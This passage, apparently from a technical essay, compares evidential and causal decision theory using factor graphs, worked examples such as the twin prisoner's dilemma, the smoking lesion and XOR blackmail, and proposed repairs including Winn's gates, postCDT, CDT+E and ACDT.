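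The constant Z cancels. The bias h(a) also cancels, because it is the same for every x′ and can be taken out of the sum. The value of an act therefore does not depend on how strongly the agent is biased towards it. A coupling does not cancel, because its score changes with x′ and has to stay inside the sum.

The bias does change other probabilities. In the temperament example, the chance of a one-box prediction was 18/32, or about 0.563, with no bias. A 9 to 1 bias towards two-boxing lowers it to 58/128, or about 0.453. The agent's choice depends only on the chance of a one-box prediction conditional on her act, which stays at 0.65 if she one-boxes and 0.417 if she two-boxes.

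Character is still relevant. A trait that the predictor can detect connects to both the prediction and the act, so it belongs in a coupling.

A version of the result already exists for influence diagrams, which are directed diagrams with special nodes for decisions and value. *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (2013) turns each decision into an ordinary uncertain variable and gives every option a prior probability strictly between 0 and 1. The choice of prior is "not critical", because the method always fixes the decision before calculating anything. *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods* (2013) starts with a uniform prior and replaces it with the best policy once the calculation has found it. This matters when there are several decisions, because conditioning only on an earlier act does not cancel the bias of a later one.

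The proof fails if h(a) is zero, since P(x | a) is then zero divided by zero. One commenter on *what is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, an online post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, objects that EDT, unlike CDT, cannot evaluate acts that never happen, even though an agent has to evaluate an act to reject it. Another suggests adding a little randomness to the agent's acts and letting it shrink to zero, and thinks the answer is unlikely to depend on how one does this.

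On a factor graph, that depends on where the zero is. If it is in h, replacing it with any positive number gives the same answer, because h cancels. If a coupling scores an act at zero for both values of x, the answer depends on the ratio of the small numbers that replace the two zeros. Equal numbers make the values equally likely, while making the first number twice the second gives the first value a probability of 2/3. Shrinking both numbers in proportion doesn't change these probabilities, so the modeller has to justify the ratio.

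### Twins with leanings

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the coupling scores matching choices w and differing choices 1, and EDT recommends cooperating when w exceeds 2.5, a match probability of 5/7. For other payoffs, let T be the reward for defecting against a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff for cooperating against a defector. Clamping each act in turn gives:

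E[U | cooperate] = (Rw + S) / (w + 1)

E[U | defect] = (T + Pw) / (w + 1)

Cooperating is therefore better when w > (T − S)/(R − P).

These thresholds assume that the twin has no leaning of her own. Suppose she leans towards defection by 3 to 1, while w is 4. If the agent cooperates, the weights are 4 × 1 = 4 for a cooperating twin and 1 × 3 = 3 for a defecting one. If the agent defects, they are 1 × 1 = 1 and 4 × 3 = 12. Hence:

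E[U | cooperate] = 3 × 4/7 ≈ 1.71

E[U | defect] = 5 × 1/13 + 1 × 12/13 ≈ 1.31

The agent still cooperates, though for a smaller reward. The twin's leaning does not cancel, because it connects to a variable that the agent has not fixed. A strong leaning in either direction reverses the advice, even though the coupling is the same:

| Twin's leaning, with w = 4 | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
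|---|---|---|
| **4 to 1 towards cooperation** | 2.82 | 3.00 |
| **None** | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| **3 to 1 towards defection** | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| **10 to 1 towards defection** | 0.86 | 1.10 |

The stronger the leaning, the less the agent's act changes the probability that her twin cooperates. Once that change is small enough, defecting has the higher expected payoff.

When the model includes leanings, the overall match rate is a poor guide to which act is better. Suppose the twin leans 3 to 1 towards defection and the agent leans 9 to 1 towards cooperation. They then match with probability 48/76, or about 0.63, which is below 5/7. But cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.71 and defecting only 1.31, because the agent's own leaning cancels when she conditions on her act, though it does affect the match rate. An agent who compared the match rate with 5/7 would defect, which is a mistake by EDT's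 own standard.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The same procedure gives EDT's unpopular answer in the smoking lesion problem, which is to refrain from smoking. Clamping the act selects one row of the table linking smoking to cancer, so smoking is worth −40 and refraining −14.7, as before. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) reaches the same answer in a different formalism.

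CDT's figures of −16 for smoking and −26 for refraining depend on the lesion's original probability of 0.2 and the premise that choosing to smoke leaves that probability unchanged, neither of which is in this table. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) draws the usual causal diagram of the problem, but treats the diagram as only a heuristic that cannot support formal results without further specification.

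The standard reply on behalf of EDT is the tickle defence, named after the "tickle" of wanting a cigarette. The philosopher Arif Ahmed endorses it, according to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a review of a chapter of his book on EDT. Its premises are:

1. The lesion makes people smoke only by giving them an urge to smoke.
2. The agent can tell whether she has the urge before she chooses.
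3. A rational agent conditions on everything she has observed, including her urge.

The first premise implies that the urge screens off the lesion from the act. Once she has taken her urge into account, smoking is no further evidence that she has the lesion, so under EDT she should smoke.

On a factor graph, the defence adds a node. The graph becomes a chain, cancer – lesion – urge – act, in which every path from the act to cancer runs through the urge. Suppose 90% of people with the lesion have the urge and 10% of people without it do. Suppose also that people smoke with probability 0.875 if they have the urge and 0.125 if they don't. These numbers reproduce the original smoking rates of 0.8 and 0.2. Clamping the urge as well as the act gives:

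| | Probability of cancer | Smoking is worth | Refraining is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent has the urge** | 0.654 | −55.4 | −65.4 |
| **Agent has no urge** | 0.122 | −2.2 | −12.2 |

Smoking is better by 10 in both rows, as it is for CDT. The calculation is still pure conditioning.

The first two premises are open to dispute. Against the first, Neal notes that the lesion could influence smoking through the decision rule a person follows, as well as through her beliefs and desires. If the lesion made people causal decision theorists, noticing an urge would not reveal the lesion. Neal quotes a writer who finds this absurd, because the lesion has to cause smoking among people in general, including those who don't know that they face a smoking lesion problem. Such a lesion is therefore medically implausible, but a thought experiment can still stipulate it.

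The second premise requires very accurate introspection. Suppose the agent correctly judges whether she has the urge 90% of the time, and that the urge itself, not her judgment of it, drives her choice. If she judges that she has the urge, conditioning on her act gives smoking an expected value of −53.1 and refraining −28.7, so she refrains, because her act is still evidence about whether her judgment was right. With the other numbers unchanged, she must be right about 98.8% of the time before smoking becomes the better choice under EDT.

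*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) lists further cases in which the defence fails. An agent may lack a model of herself that allows introspection, or may see herself as one of many agents who decide by a similar procedure. The correlation may also be perfect, as when an honest, all-knowing predictor tells the agent that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she lacks it and will not. An equality constraint then links the lesion directly to the act, and self-knowledge cannot remove it. With the payoffs above, smoking is worth 10 − 90 = −80 and refraining is worth −10, so an EDT agent refrains.

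Some people doubt that the tickle defence answers the original problem. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, an online essay in favour of evidential reasoning, claims that the defence does not apply to the standard medical case and is trivial where it does apply. Neal similarly argues that an agent who can sense the urge is not in a real smoking lesion case, so her choice cannot show which decision theory is right. On this view, EDT gives sensible advice in realistic cases, but the defence does not help with the case the objection describes.

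A commenter on another online post, *Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory*, applies the objection to a robot that wants there to be no fire. The robot's model has two variables, fire and alarm. Conditioning on the alarm being off makes fire less likely, so the robot switches off a ringing alarm. A person would know that after they press the off button, the silence is no longer evidence against a fire, but the robot's model leaves the button out. The commenter suggests either adding a node for the button or using a causal graph, and prefers the causal graph because a single one can cover many interventions.

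### Evidence from deliberation

Even if the agent feels no urge, she may be able to observe her own beliefs and desires. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a proposition about them, which he called a metatickle, could serve in place of the tickle. A common cause can lead a rational person to act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. If she knows what she believes and wants, the act gives her no further evidence of the common cause.

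The argument also applies to Newcomb's problem. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains that an evidential decision theorist who follows Eells smokes and takes both boxes. Richard Jeffrey, the founder of modern EDT, gave a version that needs no common cause. In it, the agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, and by then she already knows nearly everything the act could reveal. Jeffrey also applied this to the prisoner's dilemma. If he is right, an EDT agent can lose her reason to cooperate with a twin, which makes the metatickle defence unwelcome to anyone who values EDT for recommending cooperation.

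In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) objects that Eells and Jeffrey did not explain how deliberation produces this self-knowledge. He starts from a model by Brian Skyrms. In Newcomb's problem, let x be the agent's current probability that she will take both boxes. She deliberates by raising x when two-boxing has the higher expected utility and lowering it when one-boxing does. Each change in x gives her new evidence about the prediction, which may change the expected utilities.

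The gap is the probability of a full box given one-boxing minus the probability of a full box given two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected utility when the gap exceeds 0.001, since 0.001 × $1,000,000 equals the extra $1,000 from two-boxing. If the gap stays large throughout deliberation, the agent will settle on one-boxing. To express Eells's idea, Skyrms instead assumed that the gap shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act.

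For example, let the gap be 3.92 × x × (1 − x). It is 0.98 when x is 0.5 and falls to 0.001 at two points, where x is about 0.00026 and about 0.99974. If the agent starts between them, x falls until it reaches the lower point. It stops there because two-boxing is better below that point, so x would rise. The agent ends up almost certain that she will take one box. Only an agent who starts above 0.99974 becomes certain of two-boxing. Skyrms concluded that deliberation does not reliably make EDT agree with CDT.

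Huttegger finds this resting point suspicious because the agent stops thinking when the two acts have equal expected utility, even though her choice is still evidence about the box and further thought could reveal more. He therefore treats the two conditional probabilities as variables in their own right and assumes that self-knowledge keeps bringing them closer together. In his model, the agent may move towards one-boxing at first, but once the gap between these probabilities is small enough, she reverses direction and becomes certain of two-boxing. He calls the set of states with no gap the Eells-Jeffrey manifold. The agent doesn't have to reach it to settle on two-boxing, as long as she gets close enough for two-boxing to have the higher expected utility.

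The result depends heavily on the assumption that the gap keeps shrinking. Huttegger accepts that it may not, for instance if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can learn by introspection. That is a natural belief to hold about a predictor with a 99% record. Huttegger says that such an agent does not see herself as acting with integrity, because she thinks her choice is influenced by something other than her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses. This is an uncomfortable position, but he doesn't call it irrational.

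David Lewis had granted that fully rational agents never face Newcomb problems, but objected more broadly that decision theory should also advise partly rational people, who may not know how strong their own desires are. Huttegger replies that the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories, and that CDT also demands more than most people can manage, because it requires beliefs about every relevant causal relationship.

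An agent who knows her final beliefs, desires and decision rule may also be able to deduce her act. The other act then has probability zero, so conditioning on it again means dividing by zero. Huttegger deals with this by treating certainty as the limit of near-certainty. In the twin dilemma, what the agent knows must determine her twin's act but not her own, which is hard to imagine if the twin is an exact copy.

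### Causal structure as a pattern of independence

Christiano generalises the tickle defence in *what is causality to an evidential decision theorist*. He argues that causation matters to an evidential reasoner's decisions only through the statistical relationships that a causal diagram implies, such as which variables become independent once others are known. This is his reply to the common objection that EDT must be wrong because good decisions depend on telling correlation from causation.

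He argues that EDT and CDT agree if the agent's beliefs contain the independences that her causal diagram implies and she conditions on her act together with all the inputs to her decision. In the smoking lesion problem, the urge to smoke is one of these inputs. Once she knows every input, no path is open from the act back through its causes to the outcome. Any remaining dependence runs through the act's effects, so conditioning gives the same answer as intervening.

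EDT and CDT can still disagree when a dependence has no physical cause. Christiano's examples are two identical agents and an agent whose decision someone else can predict accurately. An evidential reasoner treats the logical facts about her decision as if they caused events elsewhere, while a causal decision theorist ignores those correlations. Christiano sees this as a strength of EDT because it extends the idea of causation to logical facts without a separate theory.

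The strongest reply in the thread is that causal graphs and statistical graphs are different kinds of object. A → B → C and A ← B ← C imply the same statistical relationships, but intervening on B affects C in the first graph and A in the second. Statistics alone therefore cannot determine a causal graph.

Christiano accepts the example but questions its relevance, because his diagrams include the agent's decision. If the decision influences A, the two graphs become

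decision → A → B → C

decision → A ← B ← C

The decision is evidence about C in the first graph, but in the second it is independent of C as long as A is unknown. The direction of the arrows now makes a statistical difference, which an EDT agent can take into account.

This answers the objection for the effects of the agent's own act, but not for causal relations in general. Another commenter notes that an agent may want to learn how variables in the world affect one another before she decides anything, and suspects that EDT and CDT could differ about which information to gather. A third raises prediction markets that estimate what will happen if politicians adopt a policy. A voter who uses such a market conditions on the politicians' choice, but her own choice is whether to support the policy, so she hasn't conditioned on her own act or its inputs.

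Commenters also dispute the second condition. One argues that an agent must already have causal knowledge to identify the inputs to her decision. Another replies that any decision theory needs inputs, and that an agent can know what she has observed without a causal model. But, as someone points out in a further comment, an agent cannot condition on inputs that are hidden from introspection. If there are such inputs, Christiano's argument faces the same difficulty as the tickle defence.

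### When it is best to do nothing

Almost all the disputed cases involve an unusual correlation between an act and a state of the world. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, offers an everyday objection to EDT. Your computer usually works but sometimes freezes, there is no repair shop nearby, and you know nothing about computers. You should leave it alone. He derives this from two claims:

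- Leaving the computer alone does not change the probability that it works.
- Trying to repair it lowers that probability.

In his formal example, a machine works only when a part X matches a hidden state U. The agent can force X into its first position, force it into its second, or leave the machine alone and go to see a film. Suppose U is equally likely to be in either state, and X matches it 90% of the time when left alone. The machine then works with probability 0.9 if the agent leaves it alone. Forcing X into either position breaks its link to U and lowers the probability to 0.5.

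Vassend argues that EDT cannot accommodate both claims. Let W mean that the machine works, and let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the three acts, with A₃ for the film. The overall probability that it works is an average:

P(W) = P(W | A₁) P(A₁) + P(W | A₂) P(A₂) + P(W | A₃) P(A₃)

If P(W | A₃) equals P(W) and the other two conditional probabilities are lower, their weighted average is below P(W), but it must equal P(W). Conditioning on extra variables does not remove this contradiction. CDT avoids it by treating "do nothing" as an operation that leaves the original probabilities unchanged.

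The proof needs the assumption, which Vassend does not state, that A₁ or A₂ has a positive probability. Otherwise the average does not fall below P(W). Both claims can therefore hold under EDT, but only if the agent is certain to leave the machine alone and still has conditional probabilities for the other acts, which Vassend's framework allows.

Reviewers suggested that an EDT agent could drop the first claim and say that leaving the system alone raises the probability that it works. Vassend objects that the agent's probability that the system works would then depend on its probabilities for its own acts, which Vassend finds strange. For example, if a computer freezes about once every three weeks, it seems natural to give it a probability of 2/3 of getting through next week. But if there is a 0.1 probability that you will try to repair it, and trying would reduce its chance to 1/3, the overall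 probability becomes 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.63.

This is less strange if the record of past freezes comes from weeks when nobody tampered with the computer. Then 2/3 is the probability given that you leave the computer alone, and the overall probability should be lower if you might interfere. The cancellation result also shows that a bias towards repairing the computer changes the overall probability but neither of the conditional ones. EDT compares only the conditional probabilities, so the bias does not affect its choice.

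It is harder to say where the conditional probabilities come from. When nobody touches the machine, it works 90% of the time that X is in its first position. An EDT agent who equated forcing X into that position with finding it there would put the machine's chance of working at 0.9 instead of 0.5. As with the fire alarm, she can avoid the mistake by adding a separate node for her act. Vassend accepts that this gives the right advice, but objects that the new probabilities come from causal reasoning. He argues that if EDT can be used with any conditional probabilities, it can be made to give the same advice as CDT in every case, including the smoking lesion, and the two theories no longer disagree about anything substantial. Critics of the post about random variables made the same complaint.

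An EDT agent can partly answer this by using only evidence from cases like her own. If other people have forced X into position, she can count how often the machine worked afterwards and get 0.5 without a theory of causation. If nobody has tried it, she has to predict the result from her understanding of the machine, which most people would call causal reasoning.

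## What intervening means when a graph has no arrows

An EDT agent can use a factor graph without adding anything to it. A CDT agent also needs to know what would happen to the other variables if something outside the graph set her action, which the graph does not specify.

### One table, several answers

Let A and B be two choices, each of which is C half the time and D half the time, and suppose they match with probability 0.8. The two matching combinations then have probability 0.4 each and the two differing ones 0.1 each. Now somebody sets A to C. The probability that B is also C depends on where the match comes from:

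- If A causes B, it is 0.8.
- If B causes A, it is 0.5, because overriding A has no effect on its cause.
- If a common cause drives both, it is again 0.5.

The table of probabilities is the same in all three cases, but what CDT recommends depends on the case. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, let A be the agent's choice and B her twin's. If A causes B, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. In the other two cases, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 3.

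Other answers are possible too, because A might influence B and also share a hidden cause with it. In half of all cases A would have been C anyway, so setting it to C changes nothing, and B is also C in four-fifths of these, or 0.4 of all cases. In the other half A would have been D, and the table doesn't show what B would be if A were switched to C. B might be C in none of those cases or in all of them, so the probability that B is C when A is set to C could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9.

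If the agent intervenes by deleting the factor that normally determines her act, the result depends on how the distribution is split into factors. The table above equals both P(a) × P(b | a) and P(b) × P(a | b). With a fixed at C, deleting P(a) from the first product leaves P(b | C), which gives 0.8, while deleting P(a | b) from the second leaves P(b), which gives 0.5.

*Estimating Causal Effects in Partially Directed Parametric Causal Factor Graphs* (2024) covers graphs in which only some connections have arrows. It defines intervention only for fully directed graphs. A graph with plain lines represents every fully directed graph that implies the same independences, and a modeller without further knowledge has to consider the effect of the intervention in each of them. The effect is unique if she knows all the direct causes of the variable she intervenes on, even if lines elsewhere lack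 arrows. If a plain line connects the agent's choice to the twin's, she has to know whether the twin's choice is a cause of the agent's to get a unique effect of intervening on the agent's choice.

Ignoring causal structure may do little harm in everyday decisions. *Decision Making via Graphical Models*, a book chapter, describes a heuristic in which a person lists the possible causes of the outcome she wants, then picks the one that makes the outcome most probable when she conditions on it. This heuristic came close to the best possible results in a large simulation. Skipping the causal calculation changed the estimated values of the acts, but usually not their order. The person still needs causal knowledge to draw up the list, and the heuristic works best when the possible causes are not strongly associated with one another. In the smoking lesion problem, skipping the causal calculation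 does change the order of the acts.

### Marking the direction of a factor

The simplest fix is to put the arrows back, as Frey does when he marks a factor as a conditional distribution for one of its variables. The factor's values alone don't determine the direction. For example, a factor that equals 0.8 when two choices match and 0.2 when they differ sums to 1 over either choice with the other held fixed, so either choice could be the child.

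An arrow of this kind is still only a fact about probabilities. Winn (2012), in *Causality with Gates*, adds a rule for intervening. A gate is a container that switches the factors inside it on or off, depending on the value of another variable. Formally, it raises them to a power:

(f₁ × f₂ × …)^δ

where δ is 1 if the gate is on and 0 if it is off. A positive number raised to the power 0 is 1, so factors in a closed gate have no effect.

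Winn represents a possible intervention on a variable Z by adding a yes-or-no variable, doZ, and two gates. When doZ is false, one gate switches on the factor that connects Z to its usual causes. When doZ is true, that gate closes and the other switches on a factor for the intervention. This factor can force Z to a particular value or set it by a coin toss, as in a randomised trial.

Winn's example has a genotype that influences both smoking and lung cancer, while smoking also causes cancer through tar in the lungs. These connections form a loop, so ordinary message passing would not be exact. Setting a person's smoking closes the gate between genotype and smoking, which breaks the loop. The messages then give the exact answer:

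P(cancer | do(smoke)) = Σ P(tar | smoke) × Σ P(cancer | tar, genotype) × P(genotype)

The first sum runs over levels of tar and the second over genotypes. Each genotype keeps its population probability, because the intervention is not evidence about genotype. Winn also shows that the independences in a gated graph yield the three rules of Pearl's do-calculus, a system for turning statements about interventions into statements about observations. He concludes that probabilistic inference alone is enough for causal reasoning.

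That conclusion holds once the gates are in place. For the smoking lesion, the modeller puts a gate around the factor that connects the lesion to smoking. When the gate closes, the agent's choice no longer changes the probability of the lesion, so she smokes. If the twins' similarity comes from a school they both attended, a gate around the factor between the school and the agent's act leaves the probability that the other twin cooperates at 0.5, and the agent defects. Directed factors with gates therefore give the same answers as CDT in both problems. To place the gates, the modeller has to know in advance which factors determine the act.

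### Stating which factors an intervention changes

A modeller can also do without arrows by specifying what each intervention alters. *Intervention Generalization* (Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues, 2023) proposes interventional factor models, in which some factors depend on switches as well as on ordinary variables. Each switch represents an intervention, and the graph shows which factors it affects. The model requires no assumptions about cycles or hidden causes. Intended uses include cell experiments, where feedback is common and researchers often see only a single snapshot.

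Suppose researchers can apply three treatments to cells, but nobody has tried all three together. One factor depends on treatments 1 and 2, and another on treatments 2 and 3. A cell survives with probability 0.5 under treatment 2 alone, 0.8 under treatments 1 and 2, and 0.6 under treatments 2 and 3, so the odds of survival are 1, 4 and 1.5. Adding treatment 1 to treatment 2 multiplies the odds by 4. No factor contains both treatment 1 and treatment 3, so treatment 1 must have the same effect when treatment 3 is also present. The odds under all three treatments are therefore 4 × 1.5 = 6, a survival probability of 6/7, or about 0.86.

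Applying this model to acausal choice is a construction, but it clarifies the dispute. Suppose that setting the agent's act changes only a bias, meaning a factor connected to the act alone. This factor cancels when one conditions on the act, so the twin's choice has the same probability given the act as before. Intervening and conditioning therefore agree, and the CDT agent cooperates. If the intervention instead removes the factor coupling the two choices, the twin's choice no longer depends on the agent's, and she defects. In the lesion case, nearly everyone would say that setting the act removes the factor between smoking and the lesion.

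Experiments could settle such questions for cells, because researchers can apply a treatment and see which dependences survive. Exact twins also pose a technical problem. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues assume that every factor is positive, but an equality constraint is a factor that equals zero whenever the twins' choices differ. If an experimenter forced one twin to defect while the other cooperated, the result would be a combination that the original model rules out, so earlier data could not predict what would happen.

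### Reading plain lines as feedback

If two neighbours keep adjusting their choices to each other until they settle, the plain line between them stands for influence in both directions. For such cases, *Modeling Discrete Interventional Data using Directed Cyclic Graphical Models* (2012) interprets an arrow from i to j as a statistical dependence that remains if somebody sets i but disappears if somebody sets j. Two arrows in opposite directions form a cycle, and setting either variable leaves only the arrow that points away from it. On this reading, the dependence between two effects of a common cause disappears if somebody sets either effect.

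Steffen Lauritzen and Thomas Richardson worked out what intervention means in chain graphs, which contain both arrows and plain lines. *On a hypergraph probabilistic graphical model* (2018) restates their formula. It treats each group of variables joined by plain lines as a unit. If an intervention sets some members of a group, the others take their probabilities conditional on those settings and on the group's parents:

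P(everything not set) = product over groups of P(rest of the group | its parents, its set members)

Intervening on the agent's act replaces the rule by which she adjusts it, while her neighbour keeps adjusting to the now-fixed act. With a coupling of w = 4 and nothing else in the graph, the neighbour ends up matching her with probability 0.8. Intervening and conditioning give the same answer here, but not in general.

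Consider again the chain graph u → a – b ← v, in which each agent would follow her private mood with probability 0.9 if there were no coupling. Let w be 5, and suppose the agent knows neither mood. If she conditions on cooperating, her act is evidence that her neighbour is in a cooperative mood. If she intervenes, her neighbour's mood keeps its original probabilities. The results differ enough to change the advice:

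| | Probability that the neighbour matches | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditioning on the act** | 0.741 | 2.22 | 2.04 |
| **Holding the act fixed from the start** | 0.668 | 2.00 | 2.33 |

These figures assume that the agent fixes her choice early enough for the neighbour to respond. If somebody changes her choice after the deadline, the neighbour's choice is unaffected and is still C with probability 0.5. The same plain line therefore gives different answers depending on when the intervention happens.

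The feedback reading does not justify cooperation between twins in separate rooms, because they never adjust to each other. When it favours cooperation, the reason is that the agent's choice affects her neighbour's, which any CDT agent would accept. In the smoking lesion, a chain graph has arrows from the lesion to both smoking and cancer, so intervention gives CDT's usual answer. But if the modeller sums out the lesion and draws a plain line between smoking and cancer, the formula treats them as a feedback system. It then gives the same probabilities of cancer as conditioning, and the agent gives up smoking for no reason.

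Without chance, a system with feedback can have no solution or more than one. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) notes that an intervention can have a definite result even when the original system has no solution. For example, if one agent copies the other's choice and the second does the opposite of the first, no pair of choices satisfies both rules. If somebody makes the copier cooperate, the other agent defects and the contradiction disappears. If both agents copy each other, they can both cooperate or both defect, and the rules do not determine how probable each solution is.

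### Cutting arrows but keeping a common effect fixed

Garrabrant's postCDT, which he set out in *postCDT decision theory using post-selected Bayes nets*, is an attempt to get cooperation between twins without giving up intervention. The agent starts with a Bayesian network in which some nodes have fixed values. She then follows three steps:

1. Cut every arrow into her act.
2. For each act, calculate her expected utility given that act and the fixed values.
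3. Perform the act with the highest result.

For the twins, the fixed node is the common effect that records whether their acts match. Cutting the arrows into the agent's act does not affect this node, which lies downstream. If the node favours matching choices by 4 to 1, as in the archive example, the twin matches the agent with probability 0.8, so the agent cooperates. In the smoking lesion, the correlation runs through an arrow into the act. Cutting that arrow leaves the probability of the lesion at 0.2, so the agent smokes. FDT gives the same two answers, and postCDT reaches them without a special rule for either problem.

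An agent using postCDT can choose badly if she treats ordinary selection bias in her data as a fact about her own situation. Suppose she learns about strangers only from the archive, which keeps matching pairs four times as often as differing ones. A network with a fixed node for "record kept" fits her data perfectly. Under postCDT she then expects a new stranger to match her with probability 0.8, so she cooperates. But the new stranger chooses by tossing a fair coin, so defecting would be better.

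The difficulty remains when the decision-maker belongs to the selected group. Suppose a clinic admits anyone who smokes or has a certain disease, and that the disease has a probability of 0.1 in the population, independent of smoking. A patient knows that she has been admitted and is deciding whether to smoke. If her network has one node for smoking, with an arrow to a fixed node for admission, postCDT gives her a 0.1 probability of disease if she smokes and a probability of 1 if she refrains. It therefore favours smoking to avoid a disease that smoking cannot prevent. The network wrongly uses one node for both her past smoking, which affected her admission, and her present choice, which did not. The modeller has to notice this mistake because postCDT has no test for it.

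Garrabrant points out that when the agent cuts the arrows into her own act, the arrows into her copies' acts remain, which he calls "a weird bug (or feature)". Suppose the smoking agent has a copy, which has the lesion if she does. A fixed node requires the two to choose alike, and the lesion influences the copy's choice in the usual way. The agent cuts the arrow from the lesion to her own act, but her act is evidence about the copy's act, which is evidence about the lesion. The expected utilities are then the same as under ordinary conditioning, −40 for smoking and −14.7 for refraining, so she refrains. With two such copies, smoking is worth −64 and refraining about −11.

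Garrabrant suggests that postCDT may behave like CDT for an agent without copies and like EDT for an agent with copies. He worries that it mostly avoids CDT's problems by becoming an unmotivated version of EDT. The lesion example supports this worry, because making a copy of an agent should not turn smoking into a sign of bad health.

The only comment on the post defends the proposal but finds further problems in cases where the agent sees something that depends on a prediction of her act, such as Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The commenter suggests that the agent should then choose a table of responses, one for each thing she might see. An edit at the top of the comment says that this suggestion works only if the agent's decision node is deterministic. That limitation applies to the commenter's extension, not to postCDT itself.

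The edit doesn't explain the problem, but a small example shows one way randomness can interfere with a requirement that copies agree. Suppose two copies choose independently, each cooperating with probability 0.8. Both cooperate with probability 0.64, and both defect with probability 0.04. Keeping only the cases where they match raises the probability of cooperation to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, so the requirement changes how each copy behaves. If each copy's choice is certain, the requirement changes nothing.

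### Linking decisions that provably agree

Another informal online proposal, CDT+E, short for causal decision theory with entanglement, adds non-causal links to an ordinary causal graph. It treats an agent as a function that takes beliefs and a decision problem and returns an act. Two agents are entangled over their decisions if they would perform the same act whenever they had the same beliefs:

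agent₁(beliefs, decision₁) = agent₂(beliefs, decision₂) for all possible beliefs

An agent can check this without running the other agent's decision procedure, by trying to prove that the two procedures are equivalent. Entanglement is symmetric and transitive, so it sorts the decisions in a graph into groups. The agent supposes that everyone in her group makes the same choice, then uses CDT to work out the combined effects of those choices.

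When an agent can prove that her twin has the same decision procedure, she compares the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. In the smoking lesion problem, she smokes, because a lesion has no beliefs and solves no decision problem, so it cannot belong to her group. This is a more principled way to separate the two cases than using correlation, because it depends on what kind of thing her decision is linked to.

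However, the test does not allow for degrees of entanglement. If a fault reverses the twin's act with probability 0.2, the two are no longer entangled, and CDT+E recommends defecting, although an EDT agent would still cooperate. The proposal mentions probabilistic links as future work. Such links would need some replacement for the proof, since a probability alone would allow the correlation in the lesion case to count as a link again.

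A stricter version of entanglement requires the two agents to act alike in every possible decision problem. Agents with even a trivial difference, such as only one liking chocolate, don't meet this requirement. Both versions assume that the graph already has a node for each relevant decision procedure, and the proposal gives no method for finding those nodes. Supposing a different output at all these nodes together is an intervention on a logical node, the operation that FDT relies on.

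### Learning which arrows to draw

Stuart Armstrong's *ACDT* relies more on experience. Like a CDT agent, the ACDT agent cuts the arrows into her decision. She then considers possible arrows from her decision to every other node, finds out which graph predicts best, and uses that graph to choose as a CDT agent would. Armstrong takes no position on whether a new arrow represents backward causation, a predictor or something else. He argues that people also learned ordinary causation from experience, and would view it differently if they often met predictors.

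In Newcomb's problem, an agent who has taken one box and both boxes a few times each will find that an arrow from her act to the prediction improves her forecasts, so she will take one box. An agent who plays repeatedly against an exact copy of herself will find that their choices always match, so she will cooperate.

Armstrong tests the idea on XOR blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter only if either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or she has termites and will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying is proof that she has no termites, so an EDT agent pays. A CDT agent refuses because paying cannot remove termites.

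An ACDT agent considers an arrow from her decision to the letter and another from her decision to the termites. Armstrong expects that with enough experience she will keep the arrow to the letter, drop the one to the termites and refuse to pay. But if she counts only the times a letter arrived, she will find termites whenever she refused and never when she paid, which is the archive problem again. She also has to count the times when no letter came, and compare how often her house has termites when she is disposed to pay and when she is disposed to refuse.

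In the smoking lesion problem, an agent who learns from people who smoked or refrained as they liked will see that smoking predicts cancer, and may wrongly draw an arrow from smoking to cancer. A randomised trial would correct this. But in the twin prisoner's dilemma, randomising can also destroy the correlation between the twins' choices. If each twin experiments by tossing her own coin, they match only half the time. The agent will then conclude that no arrow links their choices and defect, even though she and her twin would have reasoned their way to the same choice.

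ACDT agents also cannot learn from cases that never give them feedback, and Armstrong accepts that this may prevent fully acausal trade. An agent could still engage in such trade by generalising from predictors she has met or by starting with a high prior probability for the right arrows, but in the second case the modeller is again supplying the answer.

The repairs compare as follows for a twin who matches with probability 0.8:

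| Repair | Imperfect twin | Smoking lesion | What the modeller has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Directed factors with gates** | Defect | Smoke | Which factors determine the act |
| **Chain graph** | Cooperate only if the twin can still adjust | Smoke | Which lines stand for feedback, and when the act is set |
| **postCDT** | Cooperate | Smoke, unless there are copies with the lesion | Which common effects to fix |
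| **CDT+E** | Defect | Smoke | Where the graph contains decision procedures |
| **ACDT** | Cooperate if past trials matched | Smoke if past trials were random | Which past cases count, and which graphs are likely at the start |

### Defining causes from decisions

All these repairs use causal or logical knowledge to specify what a decision does. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter (1995) instead define causes in terms of decisions. They argue that we cannot recognise an intervention without already knowing something about causes. Suppose we want to know whether wealth makes a person happy, so we give him a large sum of money that he knows is stolen. If he doesn't care where money comes from, we have intervened on his wealth alone. If he does, we have also affected his happiness directly. Deciding which we have done requires a causal judgment.

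Their definition starts from acts and states of the world. A state includes everything relevant that the agent cannot choose, so a state and an act together determine every outcome. A variable is *unresponsive* to a decision if, in each possible state, it would have the same value whatever the agent did. The decision is a cause of any variable that responds to it.

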